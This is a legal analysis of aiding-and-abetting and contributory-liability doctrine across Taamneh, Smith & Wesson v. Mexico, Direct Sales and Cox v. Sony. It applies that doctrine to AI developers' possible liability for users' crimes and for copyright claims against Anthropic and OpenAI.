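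A lower court had allowed the suit to proceed, but Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, ordered it dismissed even assuming the family's factual allegations were true. *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test*, a commentary by the law professor Eugene Volokh on The Volokh Conspiracy, takes its title from Thomas's remark that ISIS could upload material in the same way as any other user. Thomas wrote that once the companies had built their platforms and set up algorithms to match all kinds of content with interested viewers, they "at most allegedly stood back and watched". He compared them to phone companies, which do not aid a drug deal merely because the dealers arranged it by phone.

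The law rarely treats a failure to act as aiding and abetting unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. Thomas noted that the family had identified no duty requiring a communications service to cut off customers it discovered were using it for illicit ends. *Taamneh* therefore protects services more than the trademark rule in *Tiffany*, under which eBay risked liability if it kept serving a seller it knew was selling fakes. A company may not be aiding and abetting under *Taamneh* even if it keeps providing an ordinary service to a particular customer it knows is a criminal. Thomas accepted that a duty to remove users might exist in some situations, but thought that even with such a duty, the defendants' inaction was too distant from the attack to count as substantial assistance.

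The family also made a more specific allegation, that Google had reviewed ISIS videos before approving them for advertising and had shared the revenue with ISIS. If so, Google staff or software had examined particular accounts and paid them. Thomas rejected this claim because the family did not indicate how much money was involved. As far as the complaint showed, Google might have approved a single video and paid $50.

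### Weighing knowledge against assistance

Thomas considered knowledge and assistance together. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that courts may more easily infer culpable help when the defendant's acts are directly linked to the wrong. The more remote the link, the more they should demand proof of intentional aid that substantially furthered the wrong. A person who drives a gunman to a nightclub after hearing his plan gives direct help, and a court would need little more to infer a guilty purpose. The company that sold the gunman his phone contract gave remote and routine help, so a court would need strong evidence that it wanted the attack to succeed.

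A prevalence estimate is therefore weak evidence of aiding and abetting, however accurate it is. If the provider in the worked example narrowed its estimate from roughly 10,000 misusing accounts to exactly 10,000, the new figure would be stronger proof that it knew about the misuse. But the figure would not show whether the provider wanted any of those accounts to succeed, and the missing element in *Taamneh* was culpable participation.

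Thomas did not rule out holding a company responsible for all of a terrorist group's acts, or some definable set of them, if it had aided a group it knew was terrorist. Hamilton's years of work for Welch show that extensive help can make up for not knowing about a particular crime. Thomas also suggested that a company might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, sold a terrorist group especially dangerous goods, or deliberately promoted that group's content. Because such help would be more direct and active, a plaintiff might need less proof of intent. In Smith & Wesson two years later, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a defendant can aid a broad category of misconduct only if its participation is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable".

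Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Thomas's opinion but wrote a short concurrence, quoted by the law firm Akerman, calling the decision "narrow in important respects". She noted that the Court was reviewing the closely related complaints in *Taamneh* and its companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, before anyone had gathered evidence. A different record about how platforms and their algorithms work, she wrote, might lead to a different result. She also cautioned that the general principles Thomas drew from criminal and civil law might not apply in other areas.

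The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press suggested in *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* that *Taamneh* could govern aiding and abetting under any statute that does not define it. The Court has since relied on *Taamneh* in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* and, in 2026, in a copyright case, *Cox v. Sony*. Volokh agreed with the result in *Taamneh* but acknowledged that Congress's words could have supported a broader reading. A company that offers the same service to everyone may still know that it is substantially helping a criminal.

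### Unidentified dealers in Smith & Wesson v. Mexico

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor in 2021 over guns that traffickers had taken into Mexico. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a 2005 US law, bars most lawsuits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with their products. It makes an exception if the company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation caused the harm. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun dealers.

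Mexico alleged that 70–90% of the guns recovered at its crime scenes had come from the United States. It attributed more than 68% of the guns trafficked from there to the companies it was suing, or between 342,000 and 597,000 guns a year, and estimated that the companies earned over $170 million a year from this trade. Judge William Kayatta summarised these figures in a 2024 appeal court opinion, which is attached to the City of Philadelphia's *Praecipe to Provide Supplemental Authority* (2024), a filing in a separate gun case.

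These figures describe the size of the trade but do not identify anyone who broke the law. Mexico also alleged that certain dealers accounted for most of the trafficking and that the manufacturers knew which ones. It cited data from the federal firearms agency and a 2010 news article that named the twelve dealers who had sold the most guns recovered in Mexico. According to Mexico, the manufacturers had access to this information and kept supplying the same dealers.

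The appeals court thought this was enough for the case to continue. It contrasted Mexico's claim with an earlier suit by Philadelphia against Beretta and other gun makers, in which the companies had known only that some handguns reached people barred from owning them. Mexico alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were making illegal sales. If true, the manufacturers would have had specific knowledge of the dealers, even if they knew nothing about individual sales.

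The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Kagan's opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), accepted that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico did not identify any particular illegal sale that a manufacturer had assisted, so its claim could survive only if it alleged help pervasive enough to make the manufacturers participants in the illegal gun trade as a whole.

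Mexico's failure to identify the dealers making the illegal sales weakened that allegation. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who then sold to dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to think that manufacturers monitored shops two steps down the chain. The government only occasionally told companies which dealers had sold guns that turned up at Mexican crime scenes. Kagan concluded that Mexico was speculating when it alleged that the manufacturers had identified the rogue dealers.

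The list of twelve dealers might have justified an inquiry by the manufacturers, which makes that conclusion look a little harsh. But the list did not prove that every dealer on it was knowingly supplying traffickers. It was eleven years old when Mexico sued, and it ranked dealers by the number of guns recovered. A large, honest shop near the border could appear on such a list because it sold many guns and a small proportion of its customers lied about whom they were buying for. To judge a dealer, a manufacturer would also have needed to know how many guns the shop sold in total and how it conducted those sales.

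Even a reliable list might not have been enough. Kagan thought it "far from clear" that selling to known rogue dealers could count as aiding and abetting if the manufacturers treated them the same as everyone else. She accepted that Mexico had plausibly alleged the manufacturers could do more to find the rogue dealers and cut off their supply, but she regarded that failure as the kind of inaction the Court had excused in *Taamneh*.

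The Court did not decide whether the manufacturers had been negligent, because under the 2005 law Mexico could not win on negligence alone. Jackson emphasised that law in another concurrence. *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) quotes her objection that Mexico had neither tied its claims to particular violations nor identified the dealers responsible. She left open whether the same business practices might amount to aiding and abetting in other areas of law.

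### Morphine sales to one doctor

Thomas and Kagan both contrasted their cases with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a drug wholesaler's conviction for conspiring with a doctor to break the narcotics laws. Conspiracy differs from aiding and abetting because it requires an agreement to commit a crime, but the case shows how sales to a single customer can be evidence of both knowledge and a shared purpose.

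Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company, sold morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor in South Carolina. It sent him catalogues and circulars every ten days, including a slip of coloured paper that offered morphine tablets in lots of up to 5,000. According to Kagan's summary in The Volokh Conspiracy, an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. That is 30,000 to 36,000 grains of morphine a year, at least 300 times what an average doctor needed.

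An honest small-town doctor would almost certainly not have ordered so much morphine, so Tate's orders are sensitive evidence, like the witness's testimony in the bus example and unlike Tiffany's 73% figure.

Aggregate information was still essential, because nobody could tell that 6,000 tablets was excessive without knowing what other doctors ordered. The Bureau of Narcotics had also warned Direct Sales that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. That warning gave the company generalized knowledge, and its own sales records pointed to Tate. Together they supported a stronger inference about him than either would have alone.

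To convict the company, prosecutors also had to show that it intended to help. Direct Sales had given Tate special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. The Court held that a jury could infer from the evidence that the company knew of his illegal sales and meant to cooperate in them. Three years earlier, in *United States v. Falcone*, the Court had cleared people who supplied sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers. Sugar has many ordinary uses, but morphine was a restricted drug, so a huge morphine order was much stronger evidence of a crime. Regulators later required drug distributors to look for suspicious orders, whether or not the distributors meant to help the buyers.

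AI use has no obvious equivalent of the 400-tablet average. An account that sends 300 times as many requests as the typical account may simply belong to a large business. Volume would be stronger evidence of misuse for requests with few legitimate uses, such as thousands of attempts to write convincing messages from a named bank. Even then, the provider would have to rule out that the requests came from a company training the bank's staff to recognise fraud. *Direct Sales* supports drawing conclusions from quantity only when honest customers would rarely need so much, and its finding of shared purpose also depended on how the company had treated Tate.

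### Services that generate the harmful output

Facebook carried videos made by ISIS supporters, and gun manufacturers sold products that other people misused. A chatbot, by contrast, produces a new answer to each user's request. None of the Supreme Court decisions above settles whether producing that answer makes the developer a participant in a user's crime. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, published by a University of Minnesota law journal, concluded in March 2026 that courts would still have to decide whether existing law was sufficient.

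People who favour liability can point out that Thomas described platforms that transmitted most content without inspecting it. If a user asks a chatbot how to carry out an attack and it supplies a plan, it has produced something the attacker did not have before. Its link to the crime is much closer than YouTube's link to the Reina attack, so under Thomas's approach a court might require less proof of intent. The developer would also find it harder to describe its role as standing back and watching.

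Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has made a version of this argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Man (2026), in *When AI advice enters a murder case*, reported that Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had given the suspected gunman "significant advice". Uthmeier said that if a person had given the same advice, prosecutors would charge them with murder. But a person's criminal liability would usually depend on what they knew and intended. ChatGPT's answers may show how much help the gunman received without showing what anyone at OpenAI knew.

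OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A victim's widow alleges in a suit over the same attack that ChatGPT helped plan it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company. These are the parties' arguments and do not establish what ChatGPT contributed or what OpenAI's staff knew.

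The argument against extending liability is that a developer usually offers its model to everyone on similar terms, much as Twitter did with its platform. The developer chooses how to train the model and what limits to set, but does not choose each answer. Reason makes this point about Google, which cannot predict how Gemini will respond to every possible prompt. A developer that knows its model will sometimes give dangerous help still has only generalized knowledge, and supplying a useful product despite that risk is different from wanting a particular crime to succeed.

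Lawyers also disagree about whether generative AI is covered by Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability as publishers of information supplied by others. *Taamneh* did not decide how the law applies. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that it covers generative AI, citing rulings that treated automated recommendations as neutral tools. Another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, finds this argument hard to sustain when a model generates new text. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said that it would not protect ChatGPT when it creates illegal content. Even without that protection, a plaintiff would still have to prove every element of aiding and abetting to hold a developer liable for it.

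The argument that the model creates the harmful material therefore supports a finding of assistance more than a finding of knowledge. A court would also have to decide whether a company knows what is in a conversation that only its software has processed. If it does, a provider would have account-level knowledge of almost every request, including millions that no employee has seen. If knowledge requires a person to understand the material, a provider could process a detailed attack plan without legally knowing about it. A court could avoid both extremes by focusing on conversations that staff reviewed or that reliable detectors flagged, but *Taamneh* does not supply such a rule.

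Plaintiffs may be able to avoid the question of aiding and abetting. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) distinguishes between helping someone create unlawful content, which generally requires knowledge or intent, and creating it, which can lead to direct liability. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that many early chatbot lawsuits relied on theories that did not depend on Section 230. In a negligence case, for example, a plaintiff could argue that the developer should have foreseen the harm and taken reasonable precautions. A prevalence estimate could help prove that the danger was foreseeable, though it would not show that the company meant to help a particular user. A statute protected the manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson* from most such claims, but AI developers have no equivalent law written for them.

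Lawmakers could also create a new duty, as Thomas noted they had done when they wanted online services to remove content. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, according to WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). Three months later, Attorney General Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Such a law would have to specify whose knowledge counts and whether knowing the general risk is enough. If it adopted the Supreme Court's existing meaning of "aid or abet", prosecutors would still have to prove culpable participation.

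## Repeat infringers and account termination in Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications, an American internet provider, knew more about its wrongdoers than Twitter or the gun manufacturers did. Copyright owners sent it huge numbers of notices, each identifying a connection that somebody had apparently used to share music illegally. Despite these account-level signals, Cox kept serving nearly all of those customers. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, twice ruled that a provider could be liable for continuing to serve particular customers it knew would infringe, but the Supreme Court rejected that view in March 2026.

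### The repeat-infringer condition

YouTube kept its safe harbor by removing videos it stored. An internet provider only carries data between its customers and the rest of the internet, so it has nothing to take down. Section 512(a) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, which contains American copyright law, gives such companies a separate safe harbor. It applies if other people choose what to send and the provider passes it on automatically and unchanged. Unlike YouTube's safe harbor, it does not depend on what the provider knows about particular infringements.

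Section 512(i) sets a further condition for both kinds of company. A provider must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of ending service to repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", and must tell its customers about the policy. The statute does not define a repeat infringer or say which circumstances are appropriate. It also does not require the provider to look for infringement, so a policy can rely entirely on complaints from copyright owners. A provider without a policy does not break the law, but it loses a defence if a copyright owner sues.

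### Cox's thirteen strikes

Cox's contract allowed it to cut off customers who infringed copyright. The Fourth Circuit's *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018) describes how the company responded as it received more notices about a subscriber.

| Notice | Cox's response |
|---|---|
| 1st | None |
| 2nd to 7th | Warning by email |
| 8th and 9th | Access only to a warning page until the subscriber clicked to acknowledge it |
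| 10th and 11th | Suspension until the subscriber phoned a technician |
| 12th | Suspension until the subscriber spoke to a specialised technician |
| 13th | Suspension, and consideration for termination |

Cox counted at most one notice per subscriber per day and reset the count every six months. A subscriber could therefore collect 24 counted notices a year indefinitely without Cox considering termination. Cox also limited how many notices it would process from any one copyright owner or agent in a day, and ignored the rest.

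Responding in steps makes sense when each notice is only an allegation, because a warning does little harm if the allegation is false and several notices are usually better evidence than one. Cox's last step, termination, was weak. In 2009 Jason Zabek, who managed Cox's abuse team, told staff that they could reactivate customers terminated over copyright and restart their count of notices. He called this an "unwritten semi-policy". Until September 2012, Cox reactivated every subscriber it terminated for infringement.

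Cox then stopped reactivating customers, but it also nearly stopped terminating them, going from an average of 15.5 terminations a month to less than one. Of the 21 subscribers it cut off between September 2012 and October 2014, at least 17 had paid late or used too much bandwidth, for which Cox had a strict three-strike rule. Over the same period it sent more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions to alleged infringers. In one case, an employee gave a customer an "absolute last chance". After another complaint arrived, a manager ordered one more suspension instead of termination, noting that the customer paid over $400 a month.

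### BMG v. Cox and the loss of the safe harbor

BMG, a music publisher, sued Cox in November 2014. Its agent, Rightscorp, had been monitoring BitTorrent, which lets users share files directly between their computers. Rightscorp's notices named the song, the time and the internet address of the connection, and declared under penalty of perjury that the information was accurate. They also offered to settle with the subscriber for $20 or $30. Cox refused to forward notices containing such offers, and in autumn 2011 it began deleting everything from Rightscorp unread. It never looked at any of the millions of notices sent for BMG.

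A jury held Cox liable for contributory infringement and awarded BMG $25 million. On appeal, Cox argued that it still qualified for the safe harbor because a "repeat infringer" was someone whom a court had found liable more than once. Judge Motz, writing for the Fourth Circuit, rejected this reading. She reasoned that Congress wanted people who repeatedly infringed to face a realistic threat of losing their access, and that few would feel threatened if a copyright owner first had to win several lawsuits against them.

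Motz recognised that an accusation of infringement can be false. But she did not have to decide how many notices would justify termination, because Cox had ignored its own judgements about particular customers. Cox could not show any criteria for deciding when termination was appropriate, and its emails suggested that revenue was the deciding factor. The ruling therefore leaves providers some freedom to choose a threshold for termination, but they must apply it if they want the safe harbor.

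Losing the safe harbor did not make Cox liable. Motz overturned the verdict because the trial judge had told jurors they could hold Cox liable if it "knew or should have known" of the infringement. She held that "should have known" described negligence, which was not enough. Liability required actual knowledge or wilful blindness, a rule she took from *Global-Tech*, the deep-fryer case.

The instructions had also allowed the jury to rely on generalized knowledge. Motz gave the example of a provider with data showing that "some number" of its subscribers were infringing but not which ones. She held that such a prevalence estimate could not establish intent, because the provider would know only that any given customer may infringe. In her view, a provider's knowledge must be specific enough that the provider "could do something about it".

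To explain why specific knowledge was different, Motz imagined a company that rents out video recorders, learns that certain customers are using them to infringe, and renews their leases anyway. Since the company knows that more infringement is substantially certain to follow, a court can presume that it intends that infringement. By the same reasoning, an internet provider could be liable for continuing to serve particular subscribers it knows are infringing.

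Motz also required wilful blindness to concern specific infringements, and BMG had strong evidence that Cox's did. Unlike Jawed Karim's report about shows on YouTube, the notices that Cox deleted each identified a connection and a song, so Cox could have learned of specific infringements just by reading them. Motz sent the case back for a new trial, and the parties settled later that year.

### The billion-dollar verdict

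Sony Music and other record companies and music publishers sued Cox in 2018 over infringement in 2013 and 2014, when Cox still lacked the safe harbor. MarkMonitor tracked file-sharing and sent their notices to Cox, which accepted many of them. According to Judge Rushing's opinion for the Fourth Circuit, reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), MarkMonitor sent 163,148 notices over about two years. The music companies limited their case to subscribers who had received at least three notices.

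Cox terminated 32 subscribers in that time. Sony told the Supreme Court that these terminations were for infringement, while Rushing attributed them to breaches of Cox's acceptable use policy. That policy also covers other misconduct, so 32 may overstate the number cut off over copyright. Cox also terminated more than 600,000 subscribers for not paying their bills. The contrast shows that Cox could close accounts when it wanted to, but is less useful for judging whether it should have closed more of them over copyright. A company can verify an unpaid bill from its own records, but must take an infringement notice largely on trust.

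Cox claimed that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it, which would mean it had little need to terminate many customers. That figure is reliable only if later infringement led to notices that Cox counted. By this time Cox was accepting at most 600 notices a day from the record companies' trade association, so a customer could keep infringing without adding to the count.

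According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Fourth Circuit Vacates $1 Billion Damages Award in Music Piracy Lawsuit* (2024), a jury found Cox liable in 2019 for infringement of 10,017 works. It awarded $99,830.29 for each, or $1 billion in total. The law allowed up to $150,000 per work because the jury had found the infringement wilful.

The jury had accepted two theories of secondary liability. One was vicarious liability, which applies when a defendant profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The music companies supported this theory with aggregate evidence that about 13% of traffic on Cox's network was peer-to-peer file-sharing and that over 99% of that file-sharing was infringing. They also showed that residential customers with 20 or more notices paid Cox more each month, on average, than those with one or two.

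Rushing reversed this part of the verdict. Customers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online, and no evidence showed that they had chosen Cox, or bought a faster connection, to infringe. A household with many users might buy a faster connection for lawful films and games, and also collect more notices because more people used it. That would explain the difference in payments equally well.

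Rushing upheld the finding of contributory infringement because jurors could conclude that Cox had kept serving specific customers it expected to infringe again. But she vacated the $1 billion award and ordered a new trial on damages, because the mistaken finding that Cox profited from infringement might have increased the award.

Rushing's ruling did not settle whether a notice that someone used a connection to infringe last month gives the provider knowledge that someone will do so next month. She accepted that this depended on evidence, including Cox's data on how well its warnings worked. But Cox had not argued in time that the notices fell short of such knowledge, so the finding that it had the necessary knowledge stood.

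### Connections and the people who use them

A notice identified an IP address, the number that marks a connection on the internet. Cox could match the address to a subscriber's account. But it could not tell which person had used the connection, as Justice Thomas explained in the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Everyone in a household, coffee shop or college dormitory may share a single address. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet providers with thousands of customers each.

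Not knowing who downloaded a song matters less when Cox sends a warning than when it terminates an account. A parent who receives a warning email can talk to the family or change the Wi-Fi password, whereas termination punishes everyone who shares the connection. A notice can be accurate about the song, the time and the IP address and still be poor evidence against the account holder.

AI providers have a similar problem with a business account that serves thousands of people, but they often have better evidence. Cox relied on outside companies to report what happened on its network. An AI provider can usually read the request itself, and for an individual account it often has good reason to think the account holder wrote it.

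### The Supreme Court's two routes to liability

On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

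Cox had neither induced infringement nor offered a service tailored to it. It had not advertised its service as a way to pirate music, it had sent warnings and suspended accounts, and internet access has many lawful uses. Justice Thomas's introduction refers to a service that "some" customers will misuse, which sounds like generalized knowledge, but he also rejected liability for failing to end service to infringing accounts. After *Cox*, even an accurate list of infringing accounts is not enough for contributory copyright infringement if the provider merely keeps serving them.

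The requirement that a service be tailored to infringement comes from *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which film studios sued Sony for selling the Betamax, a video recorder that customers could use to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court held that recording a broadcast to watch later was lawful. Because the Betamax had this substantial non-infringing use, Sony was not liable for selling it, even though some buyers would make illegal copies.

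The rule on inducement comes from *Grokster* (2005). Two companies distributed file-sharing software that had lawful uses but that people used for massive copyright infringement. The Court held that a jury could find the companies liable because they had promoted the software for infringement. They had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more when people used the software more. The Court added in a footnote that failing to act against infringement would not be enough for liability by itself.

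Thomas treated these cases as the outer limit of liability, which is debatable. Sony sold a Betamax once and had no notice of what a particular buyer later did with it, whereas Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and received notices about them. That is why Motz had compared Cox to a company renewing a lease. Rushing had quoted the *Grokster* footnote as applying "in the absence of other evidence of intent", and she thought Cox's emails were such evidence, but Thomas quoted the footnote without those words.

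Thomas and Motz drew different lessons from the same patent case, *Henry v. A. B. Dick* (1912). The defendants had sold ink to a particular customer, expecting her to infringe a patent by using it. Motz took the case to show that a court could presume intent from a seller's knowledge about a specific buyer. Thomas cited it as an example of a seller acting with "purpose and intent". He also relied on a 1911 decision about a film, in which the Court had written that a seller's mere indifferent knowledge of a buyer's unlawful plans was not enough.

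Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that Congress wrote equivalents of both routes into patent law but left contributory copyright infringement to the courts. That gives Thomas a reason to be cautious about inventing more kinds of liability, but it also means that nothing in the Copyright Act's wording required him to stop at two. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reads the decision as apparently rejecting the older test, under which knowledge of the infringement plus a material contribution to it was enough for liability.

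According to *Knew It But Didn’t Stop It*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, copyright owners can no longer rely only on the number of notices or on lax enforcement, and will have to look for evidence of encouragement or for a service like a tool whose only purpose is to obtain new films without permission. The decision also undercut rulings against other internet providers. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit had upheld a finding of contributory infringement against Grande Communications, a Texas company, largely because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing, which is not a sufficient basis for liability after *Cox*.

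### Sotomayor's concurrence

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily. She would have kept both of Thomas's routes and left room for other forms of fault-based liability, including aiding and abetting. In *Grokster*, the Court had said that the Betamax ruling did not displace other theories of secondary liability, and Sotomayor objected that Thomas never mentioned this passage. The AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) agrees with her on this point. The association, which represents intellectual-property lawyers, had asked the Court to keep the material contribution test.

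Under Sotomayor's approach, a plaintiff could sometimes prove intent by proving knowledge. If a man hands someone a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, the law can treat him as intending the shooting even if he did not want it. Motz had used the same principle in 2018, but Sotomayor applied it more strictly, drawing on the terrorism case *Taamneh* and the gun-trafficking case *Smith & Wesson*.

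She began with the fact that supplying an internet connection is ordinary and usually lawful. She would have required evidence that Cox knew who was committing particular infringements before holding it liable for aiding them. She accepted that after three notices about a family home, Cox would know that somebody was substantially certain to use the connection to infringe again, but it would not know whether that person was a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

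The gap was wider for connections serving hospitals, military bases and university housing. Sotomayor compared the smaller internet providers that bought service from Cox to the distributors between gun manufacturers and dealers in *Smith & Wesson*. Cox did not control those providers or know which of their customers were infringing. The music companies could have succeeded without identifying anyone if they had shown that Cox's help was as pervasive as *Smith & Wesson* required, but in her view they had shown only that Cox was indifferent.

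Intent arguably should not depend on knowing who in a household is infringing. Someone who left a gun in a house, certain that one of the residents would use it to shoot somebody, would hardly be innocent just because he did not know which one. The better argument for Cox is that the rest of the household had lawful uses for the connection, so Cox had an ordinary reason to keep it running. This argument is weaker when only one person uses the account, or when a customer admits what happened. In the BMG case, an employee had recorded that a subscriber was upset at being caught "after years of doing this". Sotomayor's approach could allow liability for continuing to serve such a customer, but the majority's would not.

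### What is left of the safe harbor

Sony argued that Congress must have assumed providers could be liable for serving known infringers, since otherwise it would not have protected providers that terminated repeat infringers. Thomas replied that the statute creates defences and does not impose liability. Section 512(l) expressly provides that failing to qualify for the safe harbor must not count against a provider's other defences. Cox could therefore lose the safe harbor, as it had in 2018, and still argue that it had done nothing that made it liable.

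That answers the claim that the statute made Cox liable, but Sotomayor's objection was about incentives. Congress had offered providers a bargain in which they would take reasonable steps against repeat infringers and would not have to respond to every infringement. A provider that faces no liability for doing nothing has little reason to accept. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would do nothing under the rule Cox wanted. Sotomayor added that the safe harbor also could not help a provider that encouraged infringement or built its service for it, because such a provider would not be reasonably implementing a policy against infringement.

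She gave the example of a customer who tells a provider that he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the second provider could sell him one without risking liability. Thomas did not discuss the example. The safe harbor may still be useful against a vicarious liability claim, because its wording is not limited to contributory infringement. But Rushing's ruling on flat fees makes such claims hard to win against an ordinary internet provider, so the safe harbor gives companies only a weak incentive to keep their repeat-infringer policies.

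The result also disrupts the division of labour in *Tiffany v. eBay* and *Viacom v. YouTube*, in which rights holders reported infringement and services acted on the reports. The music companies had paid to search for infringement and had sent the notices, but only Cox could connect an IP address to a customer. Thomas acknowledged that suing individual infringers does little to reduce infringement on this scale, but he did not consider that a reason to expand liability.

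Bloomberg Law's opinion article *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) warns that a rule this simple to state may be complicated to apply. One difficulty is deciding what counts as active encouragement. Zabek's instruction to reactivate customers was addressed to Cox's staff, not the public, and it encouraged them to ignore infringement rather than encouraging subscribers to commit it. A provider that told a repeat infringer not to worry about further notices would be closer to inducement, even if its written policy looked the same as Cox's.

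### Losing access on the strength of an accusation

The strongest practical support for Cox came from groups concerned about people losing their internet connections. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, filed a joint brief. They argued that the Fourth Circuit's rule would force providers to cut off an address because of a copyright owner's "mere accusation", and that whole families and businesses could lose access. Cox Communications' *Broad Coalition of Industry Leaders Backs Cox in U.S. Supreme Court Case* (2025) lists the US government, technology companies and legal scholars among Cox's other supporters.

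The ACLU overstated what the Fourth Circuit had required. The music companies' claims covered only subscribers with at least three notices, and the safe harbor requires termination only in appropriate circumstances. The ACLU's concern about incentives was still sound. A company facing damages of up to $150,000 per song has a strong reason to disconnect a subscriber even when the case is doubtful, while most of the harm from a wrongful disconnection falls on the family that loses service. That family may also have no other provider to turn to. According to a joint brief described by Library Futures, which campaigns for libraries' digital rights, 75 million people in the United States have only one choice of internet provider.

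Learning more before acting would have intruded on customers' privacy. To find out who in a household had shared a song, Cox would probably have had to inspect the family's traffic or question its members. Section 512(m), under which the safe harbor does not depend on monitoring, is headed "Protection of privacy". Closing an AI account is usually less damaging than cutting off internet access, because the customer stays online and can often use a competing service. But for a business that has built its product on one company's model, a mistaken termination could be nearly as serious as losing a connection.

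Congress also described a more cautious way to disconnect people in Section 512(j), which sets rules for court orders requiring a provider to terminate an identified subscriber's account. Before issuing one, a judge must consider the harm to the copyright owner, the burden on the provider and whether a less burdensome measure would work as well. The judge would have less to gain from either decision than a copyright owner or a provider, but this process would be far too slow for 163,148 notices. *Cox* also leaves it unclear how a copyright owner could obtain such an order against a provider that has not infringed copyright.

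### The limits of a copyright ruling

*Cox* governs contributory copyright infringement, including claims that AI companies are responsible for what their users copy. It did not change the trademark rule in *Inwood*, so eBay could still be liable for knowingly serving a seller of fake Tiffany jewellery, even though an internet provider would not be liable for knowingly serving a music pirate. Justice Thomas did not discuss *Inwood* or explain why copyright and trademark law should differ.

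The Court also did not decide what a provider must do to avoid negligence. Motz rejected "should have known" as a test for contributory infringement because she was looking for intent to cause infringement. In a negligence claim, repeated warnings about a dangerous account could be important evidence that a company failed to take reasonable precautions, if it owed the victim a duty of care. Lawmakers could also require a provider by statute to review an account after a set number of credible reports, and penalize it for failing to do so, even if it had no wish to help the account's user.

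## Copyright claims over users' conduct against Anthropic and OpenAI

Before the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, copyright owners brought similar claims against Anthropic and OpenAI. They argued that users infringed copyright by getting a chatbot to reproduce song lyrics or news articles, and that the companies were liable because they knew about it and supplied the means. In 2025 two federal judges let such claims proceed. One judge did so because of Anthropic's efforts to stop its model from reproducing lyrics. The copyright owners dropped these claims after *Cox*, but the rulings still help show what a court may accept as evidence that an AI company knows what its users are doing.

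### Song lyrics and Claude's guardrails

Eight music publishers, led by Concord, sued Anthropic for training Claude on their lyrics and for helping users obtain lyrics from it. Eumi Lee, a federal judge in Northern California, dismissed the claims about users in March 2025. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, she found it was not enough to allege that unidentified users "might" ask for lyrics. The publishers had examples of Claude reproducing lyrics, but at a hearing they appeared to acknowledge that they or their investigators had written at least some of the prompts. Those prompts were not evidence that any customer had asked for lyrics.

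The publishers had not shown that any third party infringed, so Anthropic could not be held secondarily liable. Tiffany, by contrast, had bought counterfeits from eBay sellers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that the publishers had also failed to establish that Anthropic knew of infringement by users. Judge Lee gave them 30 days to amend their complaint.

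The new complaint relied on Anthropic's guardrails, which limit Claude's output of copyrighted lyrics. The publishers alleged that Anthropic adopted guardrails after detecting specific infringements and collected users' prompts and Claude's answers to improve the guardrails. They also alleged that Anthropic learned of a user's prompt each time the prompt triggered a guardrail, and that it had studied users' attempts to get around the guardrails and cases in which the guardrails had failed.

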